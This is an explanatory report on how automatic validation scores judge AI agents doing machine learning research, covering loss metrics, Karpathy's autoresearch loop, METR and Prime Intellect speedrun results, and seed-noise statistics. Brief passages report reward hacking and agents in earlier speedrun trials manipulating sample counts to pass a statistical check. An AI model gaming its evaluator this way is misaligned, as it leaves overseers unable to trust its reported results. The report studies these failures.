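# Validation Metrics as Automatic Judges of Machine Learning Research Done by AI

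## What does it mean to score machine learning research automatically?

In machine learning, a program learns a skill from examples, without a programmer writing down the rules. Research in the field mostly consists of changing how a model learns (its design, its data or the procedure that adjusts it), training it, and measuring whether it got better. AI systems now do some of this work on their own. A research agent is an AI system that proposes changes to code, runs the experiments and decides what to try next. To tell good changes from bad ones, it usually relies on an automatic evaluator, a program that scores each result without human judgment. The agent keeps changes that improve the score.

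How far anyone should trust a change that got in this way depends on what the evaluator measures, and on which data.

### Data, loss and bits

A model can score well on examples it has already seen by memorising them, so researchers split their data into three sets. The model adjusts itself to the training data. Researchers keep the validation set out of training and use it throughout a project to compare candidate models, deciding whether to keep each change based on the model's score on that set, called the validation metric. They also keep the held-out test set out of training, and they don't look at scores on it until they have finished choosing changes. They wait because a person who tries a hundred changes and keeps whichever scored best on the validation set has fitted their choices to that set, even though no model ever trained on it.

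The same rule can apply to agents, and *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) builds it into a research agent of the same name. The agents that propose solutions see only a public score. When a task has hidden data, a private portion that no agent can read determines the result.

For language models the usual score is the loss, a number for how badly a model predicts data, lower being better. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do that for each token in the text, take the negative logarithm of each probability, and average. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit:

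loss on one token = −log₂(probability the model gave to the correct token)

A model that gives the correct next token a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 2 bits on that token. The loss is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5, 3 bits at 0.125, and zero at a probability of 1. If the model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its average loss is (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2 bits per token.

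Perplexity expresses the same information on another scale. It is 2 raised to the power of the average loss, here 2² = 4, which means that the model is about as unsure as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. Bits per byte divides the total loss by the length of the raw text. If those three tokens cover twelve bytes, the loss is 6 bits over 12 bytes, or 0.5 bits per byte. This measure is useful because models split text into tokens differently, and the loss per token is lower for a model whose tokens are short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, lists this among the obvious problems with comparing perplexities across model families, along with differences in data. Bits per byte corrects for the differences in tokens but not for those in data.

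The loss can also be read as a measure of compression. An ideal code stores a token with probability 0.25 in 2 bits, so a model that predicts text well can also compress it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, treats "compressor" and "predictor" as equivalent descriptions of what the company trains. Plain text takes up 8 bits per byte, so a model with a loss of 1.27 bits per byte could in principle shrink a file to about a sixth of its size.

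The leading developers take this number seriously. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI published it for 13 of its models, all measured on the same set of code, which OpenAI had kept out of training. Kaplan (2026), at Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, partly because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text.

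### Finding a result and checking it

A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025) uses this example to illustrate the gap in effort between solving and checking, which is common but varies widely in size. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Some claims are even harder to check than to make. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes seconds, but learning whether it is good for people would take years.

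Mathematics has many problems that, like sudoku, are hard to solve but easy to check. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applies a system called FunSearch to one of them, the cap set problem. The task is to find the largest set of points, in a grid three positions wide along each dimension, such that no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions the space of possibilities has a size of around 3 to the power of 1,600, far too large to search exhaustively. Checking a proposed set is easy because any two points determine the third point on their line, so a program only has to go through the pairs and see whether that third point is in the set. A set of 512 points has about 131,000 pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly. FunSearch found a valid set of this size, larger than any previously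 known.

In FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, a person supplies a starting program, which can be trivial, and an evaluator. A language model receives some of the best programs so far and writes a new variant. The evaluator runs and scores it, and good variants join the pool for the next round. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the loop mimics natural selection, with the language model as the source of variation and the evaluator as the measure of fitness. The loop can work even when the language model is wrong nearly all the time, because wrong programs score badly and are dropped. FunSearch drew on the order of a million samples for its results, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) reports that the system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications,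 the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

### Why machine learning looks like a good fit

Wei goes on to propose a "verifier's law", by which the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Five conditions make a task verifiable in this sense:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
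4. The result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible (Wei's term is "low noise").
5. The check ranks solutions on a scale, where a bare pass or fail would not.

Machine learning research seems to meet most of them. An experiment is a program, so an agent that writes code can carry out all of it, and anyone with the code, data and chips can run it again. The output is a number, which a second program can compare with the previous best. Nobody has to culture cells, recruit patients or wait for a body to respond to a drug. Wei attributes the much faster progress in the digital world than in the physical one to speed of iteration, and machine learning research is almost entirely digital.

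The field also does much of the work of checking in advance. Wei observes that work done beforehand, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics contest or test cases for a coding problem, can make a task easier to check. Similarly, once someone has assembled a validation set, researchers can use it to score any number of candidates.

The propose-and-score systems already allow for such research. Novikov and colleagues put tasks that need manual experiments outside AlphaEvolve's scope, but they allow an evaluator that trains and tests a machine learning model. In their example, which improves an image classification program, the prompt includes an earlier version with an accuracy of 0.796 and the current one with 0.862. The language model then generates edits that add layers and replace the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the classifier during training). Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues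 doubt that AI can do open-ended research, but even they grant, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that agents make progress where success is easy to verify.

This is a strong case, and it seems to me right for one kind of work. If a change makes the same calculation run faster with identical outputs, measuring the run time is enough to judge it. Kirgis and colleagues name efficiency as an area of rapid progress for this reason, and AlphaEvolve sped up part of the training of the language model it runs on.

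Claims about better models fit these conditions less well. Computing a finished model's loss is quick, but judging a change to the training recipe requires first training a model with it, which can take far longer than Wei's few seconds. The fourth condition is harder to meet. Wei remarks that AlphaEvolve can be seen as overfitting to a single problem, which does no harm because solving that problem is the whole aim. The mathematicians wanted exactly what the evaluator checked, a set of 512 points with no three on a line. With a trained model, people want good performance on text and tasks that nobody has collected yet, and the validation score only estimates that from a sample. Researchers can therefore draw a false conclusion from a score that was computed correctly.

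### What "cheap" has to cover

Compute, the amount of calculation needed to train or run models, is the most visible resource that automatic scoring uses. FunSearch needed evaluators that finished within about 20 minutes on one ordinary processor. AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 compute-hours on each candidate because it needs far fewer candidates, but a thousand of them would still take 100,000 hours. Ganesan's agent is a small example from machine learning itself. It had to improve a language model of at most 20 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards, and the evaluator retrained the model from the submitted code on a billion tokens. The loss fell from 1.3376 to 1.2716 bits per byte, about a quarter of the way to the 1.0658 of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The agent's own language model calls cost $9.47 and the time on a graphics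 processor cost about $25 or more, so running the experiments cost more than generating the ideas.

One standard way to reduce compute is to run small tests first. AlphaEvolve lets a user set up tests of increasing difficulty, and a candidate reaches the harder ones only after doing well on the easier ones. This saves a great deal of compute, provided that results on the easier tests predict results on the harder ones.

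Expert time is easier to overlook because most of it is spent before the search begins or after it ends. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, subject experts spent many months working out the hidden constraints and the scoring needed to guide the system to valid solutions. After the agents had finished, Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours reading the logs behind just two papers. Ganesan tried to remove people from the setup entirely. In three runs, an agent chose the problem and wrote the evaluator, and other programs and agents then tested the evaluator on known cases, attacked it and rechecked the final result. In one run, the score pointed the wrong way and none of the checks caught it. Three runs are a small sample, but this failure shows that an evaluator is itself a piece of research that somebody has to verify.

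Slow checks also limit a search. Extra machines let it try more candidates at once, but they do not help much when each improvement builds on the one before. However many chips are free, a chain of 100 successive improvements takes at least four days if each check takes an hour, and more than three months if each takes a day. Novikov and colleagues make the same point about AlphaEvolve, noting that evaluation time limits how many consecutive changes the search can apply unless each evaluation can be spread over many machines to finish sooner.

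All three costs bear on a larger argument about the pace of AI progress. A software-only takeoff is rapid AI progress that comes from better algorithms and data while the amount of hardware stays roughly fixed. The progress reinforces itself because AI systems find better ways to build AI systems, and the improved systems find the next improvements sooner.

Cheap checking matters to this argument because on fixed hardware every experiment takes chips away from some other experiment, and a flood of good ideas is worth little if the ideas queue for a verdict. Kirgis and colleagues invoke Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering by which the part of a job that stays slow limits the speed of the whole. Suppose checking takes a fifth of the time in a research project and AI makes everything else a hundred times faster. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.8/100 = 0.208 of its former time, so it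 goes less than five times as fast. If automatic scores can replace the slow fifth as well, the limit lifts, and so it matters a great deal whether those scores deserve belief. A measured gain can mislead in five ways:

1. Two runs of the same recipe end with different scores because of random starting values and data order, so a small gain may be nothing more than this seed noise.
2. When earlier scores on a validation set guide later choices, part of the gain may hold on that set alone, an effect that researchers call adaptive overfitting.
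3. An agent may raise the score in a way that defeats its purpose, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, and this is specification gaming or reward hacking.
4. A change that helps a small, cheap model may do nothing for a large one, or make it worse.
5. The metric may leave out what people want from the model, so that the loss really does fall and the model is no more useful than before.

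## What can an AI agent achieve when a single number judges its experiments?

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later headed AI at Tesla, let a coding agent spend two days trying to improve the training of a small language model. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. The system, which Karpathy called autoresearch, is very simple. The agent edits one file to try to lower one number.

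### One file, five minutes, keep or revert

The agent may edit a single file, which holds the model and the whole training procedure in 630 lines of Python. The data and the scoring code are off limits. If the agent could edit those as well, it could lower the loss by switching to easier validation text. Karpathy also wrote a plain text file of instructions, which sets out what the agent should do and what it must leave alone. Then the loop starts:

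1. The agent reads the training code and the results so far, and thinks of a change.
2. It edits the file.
3. The program trains a model on one graphics processor (GPU) and stops after five minutes.
4. The frozen scoring code computes the model's loss on the validation set, in bits per byte.
5. If the loss is lower than the previous best, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. If not, the agent puts the file back as it was.

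Twelve five-minute runs fit into an hour, so the agent can run about 100 experiments overnight. Bits per byte is the only criterion for judging them, so the agent doesn't have to explain why a change works.

The agent follows a single path, whereas AlphaEvolve keeps a pool of programs, so it can miss good ideas. Suppose a deeper network helps only together with a lower learning rate (the size of the adjustments the model makes during training). Each change alone raises the loss, so the agent reverts it. To find the improvement, it has to try both changes at once. Karpathy wants later versions to have many agents exploring different paths in parallel, more like a research community than a single PhD student.

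### What the loop found

In one run that Karpathy published, the agent did 126 experiments and the validation loss fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte, a drop of 2.8%. An ideal code based on the first model would compress a gigabyte of such text to about 125 megabytes, and one based on the last model to about 121. The training alone took ten and a half hours on one GPU.

The successful changes were modest. Kahn describes the agent as adjusting the training code and the network's initial settings, which amounts to tuning a design that already worked. Only about one experiment in 35 helped in the two-day run. A human researcher with that record might well get discouraged, but each failure takes only five minutes on a chip and needs no human attention, so the agent can try many experiments.

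Some critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that Google, Microsoft and others have used for years to search automatically for good model designs and settings. AutoML also runs a loop of experiments against a score, but it tends to generate candidates through random variation or evolutionary algorithms, while a language model can read research papers and form a hypothesis about what to try. Karpathy answered that the older search methods were useless by comparison, because his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. Giving both methods the same 700 runs on the same code would easily settle this. Without such a test, the 20 improvements show that the loop works, but not how much the language model contributed.

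Karpathy wrote that a swarm of agents can work on any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, or that has a more efficient proxy such as training a smaller network. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, tried autoresearch on a model trained on company data and reported a 19% performance gain from 37 experiments run overnight.

### Why the clock matters

An agent allowed to change anything in the training code can make the model bigger, and a bigger model usually reaches a lower loss on the same amount of text. If every candidate trained on the same text, the agent could lower the loss just by using more compute, so a lower loss would not necessarily mean a better recipe. A fixed training time of five minutes prevents this. A model twice the size takes roughly twice as long per token, so it trains on about half as much text and has to make up for the difference.

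The fixed time also combines speed and learning in one number, so the agent needs no separate rule for trading one against the other. If a change makes the code 10% faster without changing the model, the model sees 10% more text and its loss falls. If a change helps the model learn more from each token but slows the code down, it is kept only when the extra learning outweighs the effect of seeing less text.

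But a five-minute limit favours some recipes over others. Small models and frequent updates on small batches of text do well because both improve results early. A recipe that starts slowly always loses, even if it would overtake the rest after an hour. A faster chip gets through more text in five minutes, so a larger model may win on it. The agent therefore finds the best recipe for five minutes on that particular chip. Karpathy did apply his 20 changes to a larger model, which then trained 11% faster, but that doesn't settle whether such gains hold in general.

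### What a night costs

One hundred five-minute runs take about 8.3 hours on one GPU. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that comes to $25, or 25 cents per run. The agent's language model calls cost extra, though for Ganesan's agent, which did a similar job, they cost less than the GPU time.

Expert reading costs far more. A specialist might need four hours to check one machine learning paper carefully. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $400, enough for 16 nights of autoresearch, or about 1,600 experiments. Examining the work behind the text takes longer. Kirgis and colleagues spent at least 50 hours per paper on their agents' logs, which at the same rate would pay for at least 200 nights.

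The comparison makes the loop look better than it should, because 25 cents pays only for a small model's score after five minutes, while the reader of a paper judges something much broader. Still, for questions that a five-minute score can answer, answers are now so cheap that people could stop asking which experiments are worth running.

### Scored research inside the laboratories

Karpathy predicted that all the leading laboratories would run such loops, with agents tuning small models and promoting the most promising ideas to larger ones. OpenAI's published accounts show heavy use of agents, mostly on work that others have defined. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post, the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled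 researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Long Yue (2026), summarising OpenAI's figures for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that by mid-August the company's research agents were putting in 3.1 working days for every human working day. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. Experiments per active experimenter also reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI warns against crediting agents with all of this, since its compute grew a great deal over the same period. High-level planning, such as deciding what to do or whether to continue, made up only a small share of the agents' output.

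A second post in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, lists three kinds of output: lines of code changed, research experiments, and an index of model capability. The first two measure activity, so an agent that runs 700 experiments to find 20 improvements adds all 700 to the count, including the failures. Using OpenAI's figures, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents independently completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agent computing in a day, nearly a thousand times the GPU bill for a night of autoresearch.

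The laboratories also use scored research tasks as examinations for new models. The system card (a safety and capability report) that OpenAI published for its GPT-5.6 models describes five tests of this kind:

| Test | What the agent has to do | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT | Speed up the training of a small language model on one GPU | Time taken to reach a target loss |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a pretrained model on a given benchmark within five hours | Benchmark result, relative to the original model and a professionally tuned version |
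| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine learning competition problems | Rank on a hidden test set among strong reference solutions |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level routines for OpenAI's own chips | Running time, provided the routine is correct |
| Internal Research Debugging | Fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments | Bugs solved |

The NanoGPT test, named after a compact training program that Karpathy wrote, turns autoresearch around. Autoresearch fixes the time and lets the loss vary, while here the target loss is fixed and the agent tries to get there sooner. The reward is the share of the baseline time that the agent saves:

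reward = (baseline time − agent's time) / baseline time, with a minimum of 0

If the baseline took 100 minutes, the best score a human solution has reached, 72.38%, would mean finishing in 27.6 minutes, or 3.6 times as fast. Halving that time to 13.8 minutes would raise the score only to 86.2%, so the same gain in score requires a larger speedup as the score rises.

Two of the GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, improved substantially on GPT-5.5 in this test. OpenAI adds that the task uses a small training setup and does not show an ability to design and run training at the scale of its leading models. Results were more mixed on PostTrainBench Lite, where Sol and Terra beat GPT-5.5 at choosing training data and running experiments but often fell back on a narrow set of strategies. When models spent more effort on reasoning, they sometimes tuned too closely to the evaluation and got worse results.

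Sol has also done this kind of work outside the evaluations. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how Sol, given a short and fairly vague prompt, found the training configurations, chose the GPUs and ran the script for Luna's post-training, the stage after pretraining that shapes how a model behaves. Running an existing script is much less than designing the training recipe, but it covers most of what an agent has to do between ideas in a loop like autoresearch.

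The most detailed outside evidence on Anthropic's models comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks. It based this mainly on the model's strong performance on a low-budget version of the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model to a set loss in the least time. But this strong result on a task with a single score did not settle whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, which METR thought unlikely, with some uncertainty.

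METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data from Anthropic about pretraining, benchmark scores of unreleased models, and the company's own analyses of how much AI speeds up the work. According to the summary of METR's results in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the speed-up came from automatically scored experiments and how much from other sources such as faster coding.

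### Agents against skilled people

Automatic scoring also makes it easy to compare agents with human researchers, since both can work on the same task under the same rules. METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), now mainly of historical interest, made this comparison on seven machine learning tasks, including speeding up a low-level GPU routine and finetuning GPT-2 to answer questions. Each participant, human or AI, received a starting solution, a machine with one to six GPUs, and a way to score their progress. Sixty-one human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts.

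With two hours per task, the best agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. Most of the agents' solutions were close to worthless, but the agents submitted new ones more than ten times as fast as people did, and occasionally one was excellent. For the GPU routine, agents found solutions that beat those of all nine human experts.

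Such a hit-and-miss method is useful because scoring each attempt takes little effort. If one attempt in 50 is excellent, the chance that 100 independent attempts contain at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, and the evaluator can pick it out without anybody reading the other 99. If a person had to read all 100 solutions, the agents' speed would be much less useful. Wijk and colleagues also noted that their tasks had clearer objectives and shorter feedback loops than real research engineering.

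METR has since built a broader comparison by giving models a large suite of tasks that people had also attempted, and rating each task's difficulty by how long the human testers took. From this it calculates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. Length here means how long the task takes skilled people. In METR's original results, the time horizon doubled about every four months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

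The human times in these comparisons are less certain than they look. METR's earlier analysis set the human time for a task by averaging the successful attempts and leaving out the failed ones, and it used a rule of thumb where nobody had succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting the failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons would also shift by a factor of 2.3 either way if the testers were systematically faster or slower than typical experts by as much as individual testers differ from one another. A measured horizon of ten hours could then mean anything from about 4 to 23 hours. The pace of improvement hardly changed in any version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single comparison with people.

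A single score can also measure how much a model helps a person. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave each person eight hours of active working time to make a finetuning script run faster. People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group had after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task suited this kind of test because a script's running time is easy to measure and is what the participants were trying to reduce.

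## How many reruns does it take to trust a small gain?

Autoresearch keeps an edit whenever the loss is below the previous best, however small the difference. But two runs of the same recipe usually end at different losses, so a lower loss doesn't always mean the edit helped. The losses tend to differ in the third or fourth digit, and most gains in a well-tuned recipe are about that size.

Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, tried eight changes to the recipe for a small language model modelled on GPT-2, with one run each. Six of them lowered the loss on a test set. Thomas then ran the unchanged baseline twice more, each time with a different random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator. The baseline's loss was 3.692 in the first run and 3.673 and 3.654 in the new ones. Changing only the seed had lowered the loss by up to 0.038, a larger drop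 than three of the six apparent improvements had produced.

### Where the differences come from

Besides the starting values and the data order, the seed can determine which parts of the network a recipe switches off at random during training. Thomas tried to separate the effect of the starting values from that of the later randomness. Three runs with the same starting values and different randomness afterwards had a standard deviation (a measure of how far scores typically fall from their average) of about 0.009. With different starting values and the same randomness afterwards, it was about 0.012. Both clearly matter, but three runs are too few to say much about which matters more.

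Two training runs with the same seed can still give different results. A GPU adds up long lists of numbers in parallel, rounds as it goes, and may add them in a different order each time. If it kept only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 would round back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would leave 1,000 again. If it added the two fours first, the total would be 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but training does a huge number of these sums and each step builds on the last, so tiny differences can grow. Some setups do give identical results. When Thomas repeated the baseline with the original seed, on another machine and more than a month later, the two models matched bit for bit.

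The size of the noise depends on the setup, so researchers have to measure it for their own. Thomas's three seeds had a standard deviation of about 0.015. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) gives figures between 0.002 and 0.006 for four optimizers on a model with 125 million parameters.

### The luckiest of many candidates

Noise is a bigger problem when an agent tries many changes and keeps the best. Suppose none of the changes has any effect. The second run still has a one-in-two chance of beating the first, the third has a one-in-three chance of beating both, and so on. Over 700 changes these chances add up to about six, so a keep-or-revert loop would keep around six useless changes, and the recorded loss would fall each time. Karpathy's agent found 20, which is too many for luck alone, but we can't tell from the count which of them were real improvements.

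The danger grows as a search goes on, because the largest gains tend to come first. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents worked on a five-minute training task like Karpathy's and accepted seven changes in 75 experiments. The first change lowered the loss by 0.0090 bits per byte, and a later one lowered it by only 0.0005.

A scoring script can build the same bias into a single run. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes a task in which the script checks the validation loss during training and stops at the first step where it reaches 3.28. A run that hovers near 3.28 gets several chances to dip below it by luck, and the script stops at the first dip.

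### 153 runs at one speedrun

The largest public test of how agents cope with such noise is Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026. The company, which trains models and builds tools for autonomous research, had 18 AI models work on one track of the nanoGPT speedrun in 153 runs. Each run had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access, and the longest lasted more than eight days.

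The agent has to train a GPT with 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 nats (a perplexity of about 27) in as few parameter updates (steps) as possible. It can change the optimizer and related settings, but not the model or the data. The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps. The best human entry was reported to need 2,600, though the organisers had not yet accepted it.

To claim a record, an agent launches a script that trains its recipe eight times, on fixed seeds the agent can't change. A frozen checking program accepts the claim only if the average of the eight losses is below 3.27859. At that threshold, a recipe whose true average loss is 3.28 has about one chance in a thousand of passing. Prime Intellect adopted these rules after agents in earlier trials manipulated the number of samples to pass the statistical test. The rules also make it harder for honest entries to pass.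 The public leaderboard had accepted the starting recipe at 3,250 steps, but it needed 40 more to pass here.

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists each model's best run. A selection:

| Model | Steps needed, after 24 hours of work | Steps needed, final | Experiments | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 811 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 292 | 2.9 |
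| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 427 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 963 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 185 | 1.1 |

Fable 5 closed 82% of the distance between the starting recipe and the human record, and Opus 5 closed 54%. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came third with 2,930 steps. The number of experiments doesn't explain the order, since GPT-5.6 Sol ran more than three times as many as Opus 5 and finished 122 steps behind it.

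The ranking is also noisy. Prime Intellect launched at least three runs for most models, compared them after about 24 hours and continued the most promising, so most figures in the table are the best of several runs. Two runs of the same model with the same software were about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Fable 5 led Opus 5 by only 35 steps at that point, so a repeat could easily have reversed their order, but GPT-5.5 was 189 steps behind Opus 5. I trust the ranking's tiers but not its exact order.

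More repeats would help, but they are expensive. Fable 5's best run used about 1,670 GPU-hours, or about $5,000 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026) write in *AIRS-Bench* that the computing cost of each autonomous run is one reason tests of research agents seldom reach statistical significance.

### What the better agents did

Almost every model found the same winning ideas, and Prime Intellect attributes the difference in their results to how they ran and interpreted their experiments. The instructions gave the agents a slightly too large estimate of the noise. In 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the noise itself, and those runs cluster at the top of the table. In 42 the agent also discovered that the same recipe on the same seed gives slightly different losses, which the instructions had left out on purpose.

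This second discovery is useful because same-seed noise is much smaller than the noise between seeds. An agent that knows this can run the old and new recipes on the same seed and detect differences that the noise between seeds would otherwise hide. Human researchers do this too. *PowerStep* (2026), a comparison of optimizers, matched starting values, data order and validation samples across recipes on each of three seeds.

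Weaker agents gave up on a whole family of ideas after a bad result on one seed, or took their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of its own scaling bugs. Weaker agents also discarded gains that were too small to pass the threshold on their own. The stronger agents ran borderline candidates on three seeds and used eight only when their noise estimate justified it.

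The models also went back to old results, since a change that did nothing in one recipe may help in another. Opus 5 retuned one optimizer setting under a new recipe and set a new record. Kimi K3 deleted two parts of an earlier record that a later change had made useless. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together. One late retest produced a gain of 31 steps.

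None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning ingredients all resemble published techniques, and Prime Intellect can't tell whether this reflects the speedrun or a real limit of the models. In Prime Intellect's earlier *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did about 10,000 training runs with access to other people's entries, and Opus reached 2,930 steps against a human baseline of 2,990. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline. Stronger models have appeared since August, among them Mythos 5.2, which did very well on METR's low-budget speedrun. An agent could therefore probably now beat 2,726 steps, though a step count doesn't show whether the newer models invent more.

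### What the margin implies

Prime Intellect's rule gives enough information to calculate how noisy one run is. The calculations from here on are this report's, not the company's. They apply textbook formulas to the company's published figures and assume normally distributed losses.

The margin is 3.28 − 3.27859 = 0.00141. A normally distributed quantity falls 3.09 standard deviations or more below its average about once in a thousand times, and an average of eight runs varies less than a single run by a factor of √8. So:

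spread of one run ≈ 0.00141 × √8 / 3.09 ≈ 0.0013

*modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), a Yale student's account of a class project on a sister track with the same target loss, independently reports a similar spread of 0.00145 over ten runs of the existing record recipe.

Suppose 100 changes that do nothing are each run once. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, so the winner will look about 2.5 × 0.0013 ≈ 0.003 better than it is. That is twice the margin in Prime Intellect's rule. Rerunning the winner on fresh seeds removes this bias, because the noise in the new runs is independent of the noise that made it win.

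An agent can just as easily discard a real gain. Suppose one of the 100 changes has a true gain of 0.0005 and the agent keeps the ten best for retesting. The agent would keep the good change only about 18% of the time, compared with 10% for a useless one. The agents that dropped ideas after one run were therefore probably dropping many real gains.

How many runs would catch that gain reliably? Suppose the agent accepts a 5% chance of approving a useless change and wants an 80% chance of approving the real one. These choices correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard deviations, and the formula for comparing two averages gives:

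runs per recipe ≈ 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.0013 / 0.0005)² ≈ 84

Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs. Prime Intellect's 10,000 runs in May took about 14,000 GPU-hours, or 1.4 hours each, which at $3 an hour is about $4 a run. The bill for testing one change then looks like this:

| True gain in loss | Runs per recipe | Cost for both recipes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1 | $8 |
| 0.002 | 6 | $50 |
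| 0.001 | 21 | $180 |
| 0.0005 | 84 | $700 |

Running both recipes on the same seeds can greatly reduce the number of reruns needed. If 90% of the variation in loss were common to both recipes on a given seed, eight or nine pairs of runs would be enough instead of 84. But the 90% is only an assumption, and sharing seeds can fail to help. For example, adding parameters to a model can change every random number the program draws afterwards, so two runs with the same seed no longer start from the same values.

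The Yale project shows how easily people misread p-values. The students changed the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier words, and cut training from 1,440 steps to 1,410. The average loss fell from 3.27941 to 3.27865. The project's account gives this gain a p-value of 0.0014, meaning that luck would produce a gap this large about once in 700 tries. But by the published averages and spreads, the gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so luck would produce one this large roughly one time in ten. The 0.0014 fits a different test, of whether the new average is below 3.28. The attention change does still help, because the old recipe scored 3.28316 when cut to 1,410 steps, about ten standard errors worse than the new one.

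### Who can afford it

One way to avoid many reruns is to ignore small gains. The rules for record submissions to Parameter Golf, an OpenAI contest for small language models, require an improvement of at least 0.005 nats and enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that it is real. They waive the second requirement for changes that only make the code faster, which is reasonable, since seed noise can't be mistaken for that kind of improvement. The drawback of a threshold is that ten real gains of 0.0005 each, which add up to 0.005, would all be rejected if people submitted them one at a time.

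Small gains matter in a field that advances in small steps. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists 29 successive records on the speedrun's wall-clock track that cut the time from about 214 to 132 seconds, and 12 of them improved it by less than 1%. A change in the timing method moved one unchanged record by 3.8 seconds, more than most of the later gains. Brunborg's own record, by contrast, cut the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds, a difference large enough to detect without 80 runs.

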